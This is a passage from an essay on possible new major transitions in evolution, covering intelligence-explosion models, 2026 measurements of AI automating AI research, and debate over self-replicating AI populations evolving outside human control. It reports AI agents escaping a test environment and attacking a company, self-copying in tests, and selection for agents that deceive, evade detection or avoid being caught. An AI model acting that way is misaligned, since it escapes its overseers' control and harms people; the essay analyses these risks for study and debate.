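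A stricter criterion, which counts only transitions in individuality, removes some of this bias. The list must then include the societies of naked mole-rats and the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small animals that drifts as a single body. Nobody would choose those by working backwards from humans. But a list that includes them is no longer a list of the most important changes, and Mills and colleagues call it a category error to use major transitions as a ready-made list of hard steps.

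The record can also make an innovation look unique when it evolved more than once. Mills and colleagues describe a test by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who found that supposedly unique innovations were much more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old, as expected if evidence of other instances has been lost over time. He also looked at groups that had independently evolved the same recent innovation, such as a tooth on the shell that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between 50 and 75% of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out without leaving a trace.

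Plastids show that similar evolutionary changes can have very different consequences. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of the plants took in a cyanobacterium that became the first plastid, and that ancestor's descendants now include more than 500,000 species of land plant. Much later, probably between 60 and 140 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a different cyanobacterium and began to turn it into the same kind of structure. Biologists know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. Szathmáry therefore counts this as a limited transition, meaning one that has not led to a vast range of new forms, though he adds that some limited transitions may still do so. A biologist watching both mergers as they happened would have had little reason to expect that only one would lead to forests.

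## Machine intelligence that improves its successors

Machines that design better machines would be a different kind of change from the eukaryotic cell or the first human language, which nobody planned. The machines would look for each improvement deliberately, and each success could make the next search easier.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for expecting this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided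 that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. The forecast was wrong, but Good's argument doesn't depend on the date. The argument does have two gaps.

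One problem with Good's argument is that it compares the machine with the cleverest individual. Thousands of people together design modern computers and the programs that run on them, using tools and knowledge they inherited, and the Tasmanian toolkit suggests how much depends on that inheritance. A machine that outdid any individual engineer might still design worse machines than the whole profession does. Good's conclusion follows only if a machine, or a large number of them, can outdo the profession.

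The other gap in Good's argument is that the improvements could shrink. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. The improvements would continue forever, but their combined effect would stay below 22%. An explosion requires later improvements to come faster or be larger, and Good's argument doesn't establish either.

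Good also required more of the machine than was necessary. A machine could start the process by being skilled at designing machines like itself, even if it couldn't run a country. He expected that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. But engineers build the systems that now help with AI research by training large networks of adjustable numbers on human writing and other data, and they often can't explain how the finished network does what it does.

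### Copying, numbers and redesign

A machine as clever as a person could still affect the world very differently than a person would, because software can do several things that brains can't.

A machine's learned skill can be copied exactly. In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Qi (2026) treats this as the main reason large language models, the text-trained programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, are important. Qi describes them as the third great change in what carries complex information, after life and human language. Books could already spread facts and formulas, but they were much worse at spreading know-how, such as how to choose a promising line of research or judge whether an odd result is an error or a discovery. A published paper usually omits the failed attempts that taught its authors these things, so each new student has to relearn them through practice and apprenticeship.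 A trained model captures part of this know-how in a file of numbers, which anyone who has the file can copy.

In Henrich's model of skill loss, both the copying error and the scatter among learners would be zero for exact copies of a file. Nothing decays, so a single copy can preserve a skill that would otherwise need a large population. But nothing improves by lucky accident either. Improvement has to come from further training or a new design, and a million identical copies may all overlook the same idea. Qi considers continuous learning and a diversity of ideas essential if AI is to make original discoveries. (If copies did vary and some spread faster than others, natural selection could also change them without a designer.)

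The number of AI researchers and the speed at which they work depend on hardware. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas another copy of a model needs only the chips to run it. Faster chips can also make each copy work faster. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the busiest internal platform at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a task over many steps, and 30,000 of them aren't equal to 30,000 scientists. But no company could hire and train that many people in a few months. Emulated human brains would share these advantages if anyone managed to make them.

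Schools and writing made people better thinkers without changing the brain's basic design. Engineers can change an AI model's size, training method, data and the way it works through a problem. Once models do some of this engineering, improving a model also makes it better at designing its successors.

### The research feedback model

Eth and Davidson (2025) addressed the gap in Good's argument about the size of improvements. They asked what would happen if AI systems did all AI research with a fixed amount of hardware, so that progress had to come from software.

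Software efficiency is how much performance a program gets from a given amount of computing power. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown calls gains in this efficiency "compute multipliers" in a video for investors transcribed by Willison (2026). A fourfold multiplier lets the company train a model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a more capable model that would otherwise have needed 400.

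The crucial quantity is r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the relevant research done so far. For example, r is 1 if doubling that effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

Two effects then compete. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Twice as many researchers finish that work in half the time it would otherwise take, so:

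time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that a feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. Money in a savings account earns interest on its interest, yet at a fixed rate it always takes the same time to double.

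Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. The totals soon diverge.

| Doublings completed | Total gain in efficiency | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 24 months | 30 months | 59 months |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 38 months | 5 years | 27 years |
| 20 | About 1,000,000 times | 50 months | 10 years | 548 years |

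At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take about 55 months in total, so the formula reaches infinity at that point. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before.

No real program can become infinitely efficient, so at r = 1.2 the model must fail before month 55. The model holds r constant, but r would presumably fall as researchers used up the best ideas and approached physical limits. If r started at 1.2 and dropped by 0.05 with each doubling, the time per doubling would shrink from 6 months to about 4.4 and then start to lengthen, so progress would accelerate somewhat but come nowhere near an explosion.

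*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which follows up Eth and Davidson's work, gives a probability of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from better and more numerous chips.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate what a million-fold gain might achieve. Such a gain could turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as top human experts and thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. The 1,000-fold increase in copies and fourfold increase in speed account for a factor of 4,000, and the remaining factor of 250 goes toward making each copy more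 capable. The analysis is presented as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, with little confidence in the exact figures.

Nobody knows r well enough to say which column of the table is right. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and argues that the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. One difficulty is that AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so the record doesn't show how much hiring alone would have raised efficiency, which the model depends on. An experiment could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their results.

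The long-run importance of the change depends more on how far machines can improve than on how quickly they do so. The difference between 50 months and 548 years would be enormous for people living through the change, but it matters much less for a comparison with human intelligence, because even 548 years is short compared with the age of our species. In practice, hardware would also improve during those centuries.

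### Measures of AI's contribution to AI research

Eth and Davidson model the full automation of AI research, which no company has reported. The evidence from 2026 concerns an earlier stage, in which people and AI systems do the research together.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development is done by people and how much by AI, using an R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task from start to finish. Raj reports that Claude worked at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none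 was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders can't check those records, and the index doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The exact multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. But because every model took the same test, the rise from 3 to 52 is more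 informative than either number alone.

That task has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate. In a more open-ended project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

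Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a person took an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

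Improving on someone's mistakes is easy, though. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This gap matters for the loop because a system that runs experiments well can still waste them on a bad idea. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up most of the work even if it never learned to choose good problems. But people would still set the direction, so the model's assumption of full automation would remain false.

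Reported productivity gains from AI vary widely. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. Anthropic accepts that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In March, 130 of its research staff answered a survey, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to a chart that Willison describes, the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. This spending is good evidence that researchers find the systems useful, but it does not measure results.

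The best evidence on results comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data, unreleased results and staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR based the estimate on Anthropic's own index of test scores, and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 after allowing for wider uncertainty. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, though with great uncertainty, and concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up. On that estimate, AI use alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

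This is far below the estimates of some staff, who thought in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They may have overestimated, but both figures could also be right. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 55% unchanged, the whole would go about 1.7 times as fast. Even if that 45% took no time at all, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

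METR's estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. Readers can't judge these points because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster.

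r couldn't be calculated from the 1.9 figure, even if that figure were accurate. Better tools can double the pace of research once and then leave it at the new level, as a faster microscope might. The acceleration in the r = 1.2 column requires faster research to produce systems that speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. METR or somebody else would have to repeat the measurement over several rounds to see whether that happens.

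### Limits on the loop

Scarce computing power is the most direct threat to the model's result. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same limited stock of chips. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers, without adding computing power for experiments, increases the research they complete by only 41%. At r = 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last. Dividing 1.78 by 1.41 gives 1.26, so each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before, even though the same r produced an explosion without this limit.

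One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method trains a given model with half the computing power, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that size. This helps most if small experiments predict what happens in large models. It helps less if researchers have to test each idea on the largest models, because companies tend to use their efficiency gains to make those models better. Anthropic's supervision project counts somewhat against this reply, since its result on smaller models didn't transfer cleanly.

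AI can also make more hardware usable. Brown claims, in the video that Willison transcribed, that Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Adapting to a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Brown was addressing potential investors in Anthropic, so he had a reason to choose a flattering example. Even a perfect adaptation only lets a company use chips that already exist. Building more chips requires factories and power stations, which Anthropic lists among the constraints that could stop the trend.

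Training also takes time. If every improvement had to wait for a new model that took three months to train, no doubling could take less than three months. At r = 1.2, doublings would stop getting shorter after the seventh. The first twenty would then take about 70 months instead of 50, which is still very fast. A fixed delay rules out infinite growth but not a very large change. Some improvements, such as better ways of running an existing model, don't have to wait for new training.

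The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because r includes the growing difficulty. People who sometimes raise this as an objection therefore need to argue that r is below 1, or soon will be, and nothing in Good's argument rules that out. The history of human research can't settle whether r is below 1, because the number of human researchers doesn't double whenever they make a discovery. Research can slow down under human effort and still speed up once its results add researchers.

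Many experiments outside AI research happen in laboratories, fields and hospitals, where thinking faster helps less. Anthropic acknowledges that even with more intelligence, finding out what a drug does over decades of use would take decades. The software loop can avoid such delays because its experiments run on computers, so AI research might accelerate before other sciences. Delays in other fields would still limit how soon faster AI research changed medicine or industry. More capable systems might shorten them by designing better trials or building robots, but some processes, such as ageing, can't be hurried.

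People could also choose to slow the loop. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. Checking would be difficult, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. In a post that Willison reprints, the entrepreneur Jeremy Howard proposed that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. So far competition seems to have outweighed efforts to slow down. In September 2026, as ETV Bharat notes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. During the same months, METR was finding that his company had sped up.

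The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society much as electricity did. After a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them.

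AI companies have adopted their own systems quickly. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from low single digits to more than 80% in about fifteen months. This supports the idea of a fast research loop, but it doesn't show that hospitals or governments would adopt AI as quickly, because a software company using its own software is about the easiest case for adoption. Slow adoption wouldn't make the change unimportant, since photosynthesis and industrialisation also had most of their effects late.

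Narayanan and Kapoor pose a more serious challenge to this candidate. They predict that people will stay in charge and that much human work will shift towards directing and checking AI. Machines would then greatly extend human culture, as the printing press did, without becoming a separate channel for passing on improvements. Present evidence fits this prediction fairly well, since even at AL4 a person sets the goal and supervises. But at AL5, as Mint describes it, an AI system could find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

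## Artificial populations that evolve outside human control

The research loop depends on a person or machine trying to make the next system better. Software could also change through natural selection, without anyone trying to improve it. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) use the term for AI systems whose components, ways of learning and conditions of use can all undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry, the biologist who revised the list of major transitions, and his coauthors suggest that evolvable AI could mark another shift in what evolves and what it is made of.

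### How software could meet the conditions

Artificial populations evolve under the same conditions as moths: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI will meet all three. Armies, companies and private users want different things from an AI agent, so agents will vary. Developers reuse code, data and designs, so new agents will resemble old ones. People copy the versions that work for them and drop the rest. His example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Internet Explorer died out as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft's replacement uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, the rival that had spread fastest.

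Browsers never copied themselves, though. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes a design by the mathematician John von Neumann for a machine that could copy itself and still evolve. The machine contains the parts it needs to reproduce, a blueprint of the whole, and perhaps an extra part with some other function. If a random change to the blueprint damages the reproductive parts, the offspring are sterile, but if it alters only the extra part, they can still reproduce and pass the change on. Prokopenko and colleagues identified evolving a code together with the machinery that reads it as one of the bottlenecks in the history of life. Software would start past that bottleneck, because people have already built the computers that read it.

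An artificial population could also evolve much faster than living things. Hendrycks expects that several AI generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. Retraining a large model takes too long for those figures to apply, but they are more plausible for changes to the instructions, tools and code around a model.

Inheritance would differ from that in biology too, since every copy of an AI agent can start with what the agent has learned. A blacksmith's children aren't born with strong arms, because exercise doesn't rewrite the genes in eggs and sperm. Agents could also exchange whole working parts, much as bacteria take up genes from unrelated bacteria, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) uses this comparison to explain how an AI might pick up useful code from the internet. Finally, a language model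 might predict which function it lacked and then find or write it, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings in which artificial populations could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody does either, and the versions that persist and spread in an open environment become common.

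Suppose three variants of an agent are loose on the internet, where nobody chooses which to copy. One, the careful variant, does the best work but makes few copies of itself. Another, the spreader, does almost nothing except copy itself.

| | Usefulness (out of 10) | Monthly growth | Copies at start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 1.2 times | 900 | 2,687 | 8,024 |
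| Ordinary | 6 | 1.5 times | 90 | 1,025 | 11,677 |
| Spreader | 1 | 2 times | 10 | 640 | 40,960 |
| Average usefulness | | | 8.7 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

The spreader grows from 1% of the population to 68% in a year, although no agent has become less useful or tried to take over. While there is enough computing capacity for all the agents, the careful variant also grows ninefold. If the available computers could hold only 1,000 agents in total, the same growth rates would cut the careful variant from 900 copies to about 130.

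The Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of any trait, gives the general rule. When copies are exact, it reduces to:

change in average usefulness = covariance of usefulness and copying rate ÷ average copying rate

The covariance is positive if the more useful variants also copy faster, and negative if they copy more slowly. In the example, the covariance is about −0.13 in the first month and the average copying rate is 1.235, so average usefulness falls by about 0.11. Hendrycks cites the Price equation because it isn't specific to biology.

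A breeder makes the covariance positive. If people copied the same three variants in proportion to their usefulness, the careful one's share would rise from 90% to about 94% in one round, and the spreader would almost disappear. The danger from selection among AI systems therefore depends on whether the traits that get a system copied are the ones people want.

### What evolved in simulated populations

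Researchers have watched programs evolve for more than three decades. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and he gave the programs no goal. The system introduced random errors and deleted programs when the memory was about 80% full, starting with those that were old or kept making mistakes.

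Parasites soon appeared, including one only 45 instructions long. It had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. This did the neighbour no direct harm, but the parasite competed better for space. Some hosts then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Programs that Ray calls hyper-parasites appeared next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code kept control of the parasite's processing time and used it to make more hyper-parasites. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and gave rise to closely related programs that could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded.

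Müller and his co-authors conclude from decades of work on evolving artificial populations that ecosystem conditions reliably produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Parasites and cheats did evolve in the Tierra simulation, but it provides less evidence about the manipulation of people because it didn't include any. Each Tierra run eventually stopped producing much that was new.

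In Avida, a later system, programs could earn extra processing time by performing logic functions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities arise. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they match. Programs had only one logic instruction, which was much simpler than EQU, and they had to use it at least five times, correctly combined with many other instructions, to perform EQU. Performing a function multiplied a program's rate of energy gain by between 2 and 32, with the highest reward for EQU.

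Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but not perform logic. After the equivalent of nearly 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved the logic function EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it, although they produced about 21 million variants on average, compared with 12 million in the first set. No particular simpler function was essential. When the experimenters stopped rewarding one or two simpler functions at a time, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

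The simpler rewards mattered because any particular mutation was rare. A particular change to a particular instruction occurred about once in 10,000 copies, so two particular changes would occur together only about once in 100 million. A long list of changes therefore has to build up over many generations, which is far more likely if programs with part of the list have an advantage. A step toward EQU could also be harmful. In one population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function, and only two programs carried it. One of their descendants then evolved EQU, and when Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

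Avida produced complexity when people arranged its rewards in steps. Tierra had no such steps and produced exploitation much more readily than complexity. An AI population outside human control would have no experimenter to supply those steps, which is a reason to doubt that it would keep getting more capable. But it would start with abilities that people had already trained into it, and it might write ten changes at once instead of waiting for each to arise. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Müller and his co-authors think the critical threshold is the complexity an AI needs for further complexity to evolve, which it could reach well before it matched human intelligence.

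### Whether present AI is domesticated

Hendrycks believes that competition between companies and between countries already pushes AI in a dangerous direction. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. Companies that go months without having to correct their agents will stop paying people to check them. He calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads them at others' expense. This doesn't require malice, just as male lions don't need malice to leave more offspring by killing cubs fathered by rivals. Hendrycks concludes that a few developers with altruistic AI wouldn't be enough, because less scrupulous systems would outcompete theirs.

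The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) answer him in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. In a summary reproduced in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it. Planners can select for docility, as dog breeders have done for centuries by not breeding from dogs that attack people. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry says the test of domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most roam and choose their own mates. By this test, today's leading AI systems are domesticated, since companies decide which ones to train, release and withdraw.

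Müller and his co-authors reply that farmers select cattle for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't make the animals harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because of their own superior cognitive ability. Boudry points to chess computers, which have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. His example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a drive to dominate. It offers less reassurance that AI agents will stay controllable, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to write software and use other people's computers.

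They also disagree about whether decentralised selection counts as breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose files are public. Platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals those that are good at attacks. Müller and his co-authors think this is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners created breeds without central direction, and that their different tastes made the breeds diverge. He argues that any harm would come from human aims, as it does with cigarettes. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but dividing control among thousands of people means that no one can reverse the result.

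The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between the two scenarios. It keeps an archive of programs that write code, picks one, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests how well that version works. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are gradually approaching an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that determine which programs leave offspring. He has the better argument about control, but the system shows that people no longer need to design the variants themselves.

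The exchange continued in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding could go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, yet a model doing ten million tasks a day would fail about 100 times. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected on appearance and behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. However, a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so it could harm far more people than one dangerous dog.

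Deception is another point of disagreement. Müller and colleagues think an AI could use it to gain power over people, and use that power to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks a language model's deceptive output just imitates human writing, because the model's survival doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. That conclusion seems premature, because companies keep and build on the models that users like, and Hendrycks notes that an AI can spread by appearing useful. Misleading answers could therefore become more common through ordinary human choices, without any intent on the model's part. Boudry adds that AI companies retrain their models when they notice deception, but retraining doesn't remove the deception they miss.

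Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, which they present as evidence that the danger is near. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The incident counts against the idea that AI systems only wait for instructions. But an escape starts an evolving population only if the escaped agents keep reproducing and inherited differences affect how many copies they leave.

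Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the harm of going without a technology. He cites countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He still supports the group's proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how close such a release is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest measuring this directly.

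### Containing a population that has escaped

Attempts to remove an evolving population can make it harder to remove. Suppose a million copies of an agent are loose and 100 of them are good at avoiding detection. A clean-up deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the evasive ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 90 evasive ones remain, so the evasive share has risen from 0.01% to 8%. If the population doesn't grow, an identical second clean-up leaves about one ordinary copy and 81 evasive ones. Müller and his co-authors compare this with antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria.

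Boudry agrees that escaped AI would probably be very hard to eliminate. He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, since defenders have held off computer viruses for decades and could use obedient AI against escaped AI. But success against viruses is weak evidence about software that evolves, because viruses hardly evolve. Lenski and colleagues noted in 2003 that viruses, unlike the programs in Avida, needed direct intervention to mutate and evolve. Boudry points out that some viruses do alter their own code, but they do so to disguise themselves, which is a much smaller change than gaining new abilities.

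Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey. An escaped population might resemble a parasite while it needed people to run power stations and make chips. If it no longer needed them, it would compete with them for land, energy and materials. People and their livestock came to outweigh wild mammals without anyone intending to remove wild mammals in general. Boudry acknowledges that humans are an exception, having wiped out several large species, but he expects escaped AI to face capable, obedient AI rather than large, dumb animals. That defence depends on people keeping control of the obedient systems.

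### Mirror-image life

Biologists have considered the possibility of a new evolving population, mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, and all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made them, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against doing so in the journal *Science*. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so mirror bacteria might escape many of these controls and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

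The later debate has mostly been about where research should stop. Individual mirror-image molecules can't reproduce, and some could serve as long-lasting medicines, so chemists who work on them don't want a ban on mirror cells to cover their work. Scientists also disagree about how well a mirror bacterium would survive outside a laboratory.

Even a very successful mirror bacterium would adapt in the usual way, through random mutation and selection over many generations, so it would add a competitor without changing how adaptation works. But if it permanently destroyed much of the life on Earth, it would matter far more than many real innovations in heredity.

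### New competitors or a new way of adapting

Evolvable AI is harder to classify. Open Forum observes that growing complexity and cooperation among AI agents resemble past major transitions but also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a new transition. A new realm of intelligent life would qualify as a major transition, and a lasting union of people and machines might too.

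Inheriting acquired skills, exchanging useful parts and deliberately designing variants would all be new to biology, but people already do these things through culture when they teach what they have learned, borrow techniques from strangers and plan their inventions. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, evolvable AI is mostly a faster branch of that culture. In an ecosystem scenario, its improvements would pass from one system to the next whether or not anyone wanted or understood them. Evolvable AI would then have its own channel of inheritance, which would make it a new adaptive change rather than an extension of human culture.

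That channel wouldn't guarantee impressive results. Tierra's parasites succeeded by becoming shorter and losing an ability their ancestor had. Large AI models need a lot of storage and computing power, so an environment that favours fast copying might favour small, crude programs over ones that can learn and plan. Such a population could be a permanent pest, perhaps a disastrous one, but it would adapt much as bacteria do. It could rival human intelligence only if the ability to learn and design gained an agent more computing power than that ability used.

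## Individuals joining into larger wholes

Several of the major transitions in evolution happened when organisms that had lived separately became parts of a larger one, as cells did in the animal body. Some biologists think people may be going through a similar change, either with one another or with machines. If a society, or a partnership of people and AI, began to reproduce as a whole, natural selection could give it adaptations that none of its members had chosen.

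### Human societies as organisms

Writers since Plato have compared societies to living bodies. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, quantified the comparison using three criteria that he and a colleague had already applied to multicellular organisms and insect colonies. Size is the number of members. Specialisation is how much members differ in what they do, which he measures in a society roughly by the number of occupations. Inseparability means that members, alone or in small groups, can't survive and reproduce apart from the whole. A wolf can leave its pack, find a mate and start an independent pack, but an ant worker can't start a colony.

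Carmel then followed the largest political unit of each period over the past 12,000 years.

| Period | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 years ago | Forager tribe | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| 15,000 to 12,000 years ago | Linked settlements in the Levant | A few thousand | No sign of an increase |
| From 5,800 years ago | Uruk, a Mesopotamian city-state | About 90,000, with its surroundings | More than 10 |
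| From 5,100 years ago | Egypt | 0.9 million, later 1.6 million | More than 60 by 3,900 years ago |
| About 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Today | Modern states | More than 1 billion (China) | 5,412 (United States) |

He dates inseparability to the Mesopotamian city-states. Once weavers, soldiers and temple builders depended on one another, no small group knew enough to start again elsewhere. Less specialised farmers could still start again, as Polynesians did when they settled Easter Island in the twelfth or thirteenth century.

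Carmel has no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past, so he infers inseparability mainly from specialisation. The two criteria are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two. His record of size also lists only new highs, so it could not have shown a decline, but the roughly ten-million-fold increase was not guaranteed.

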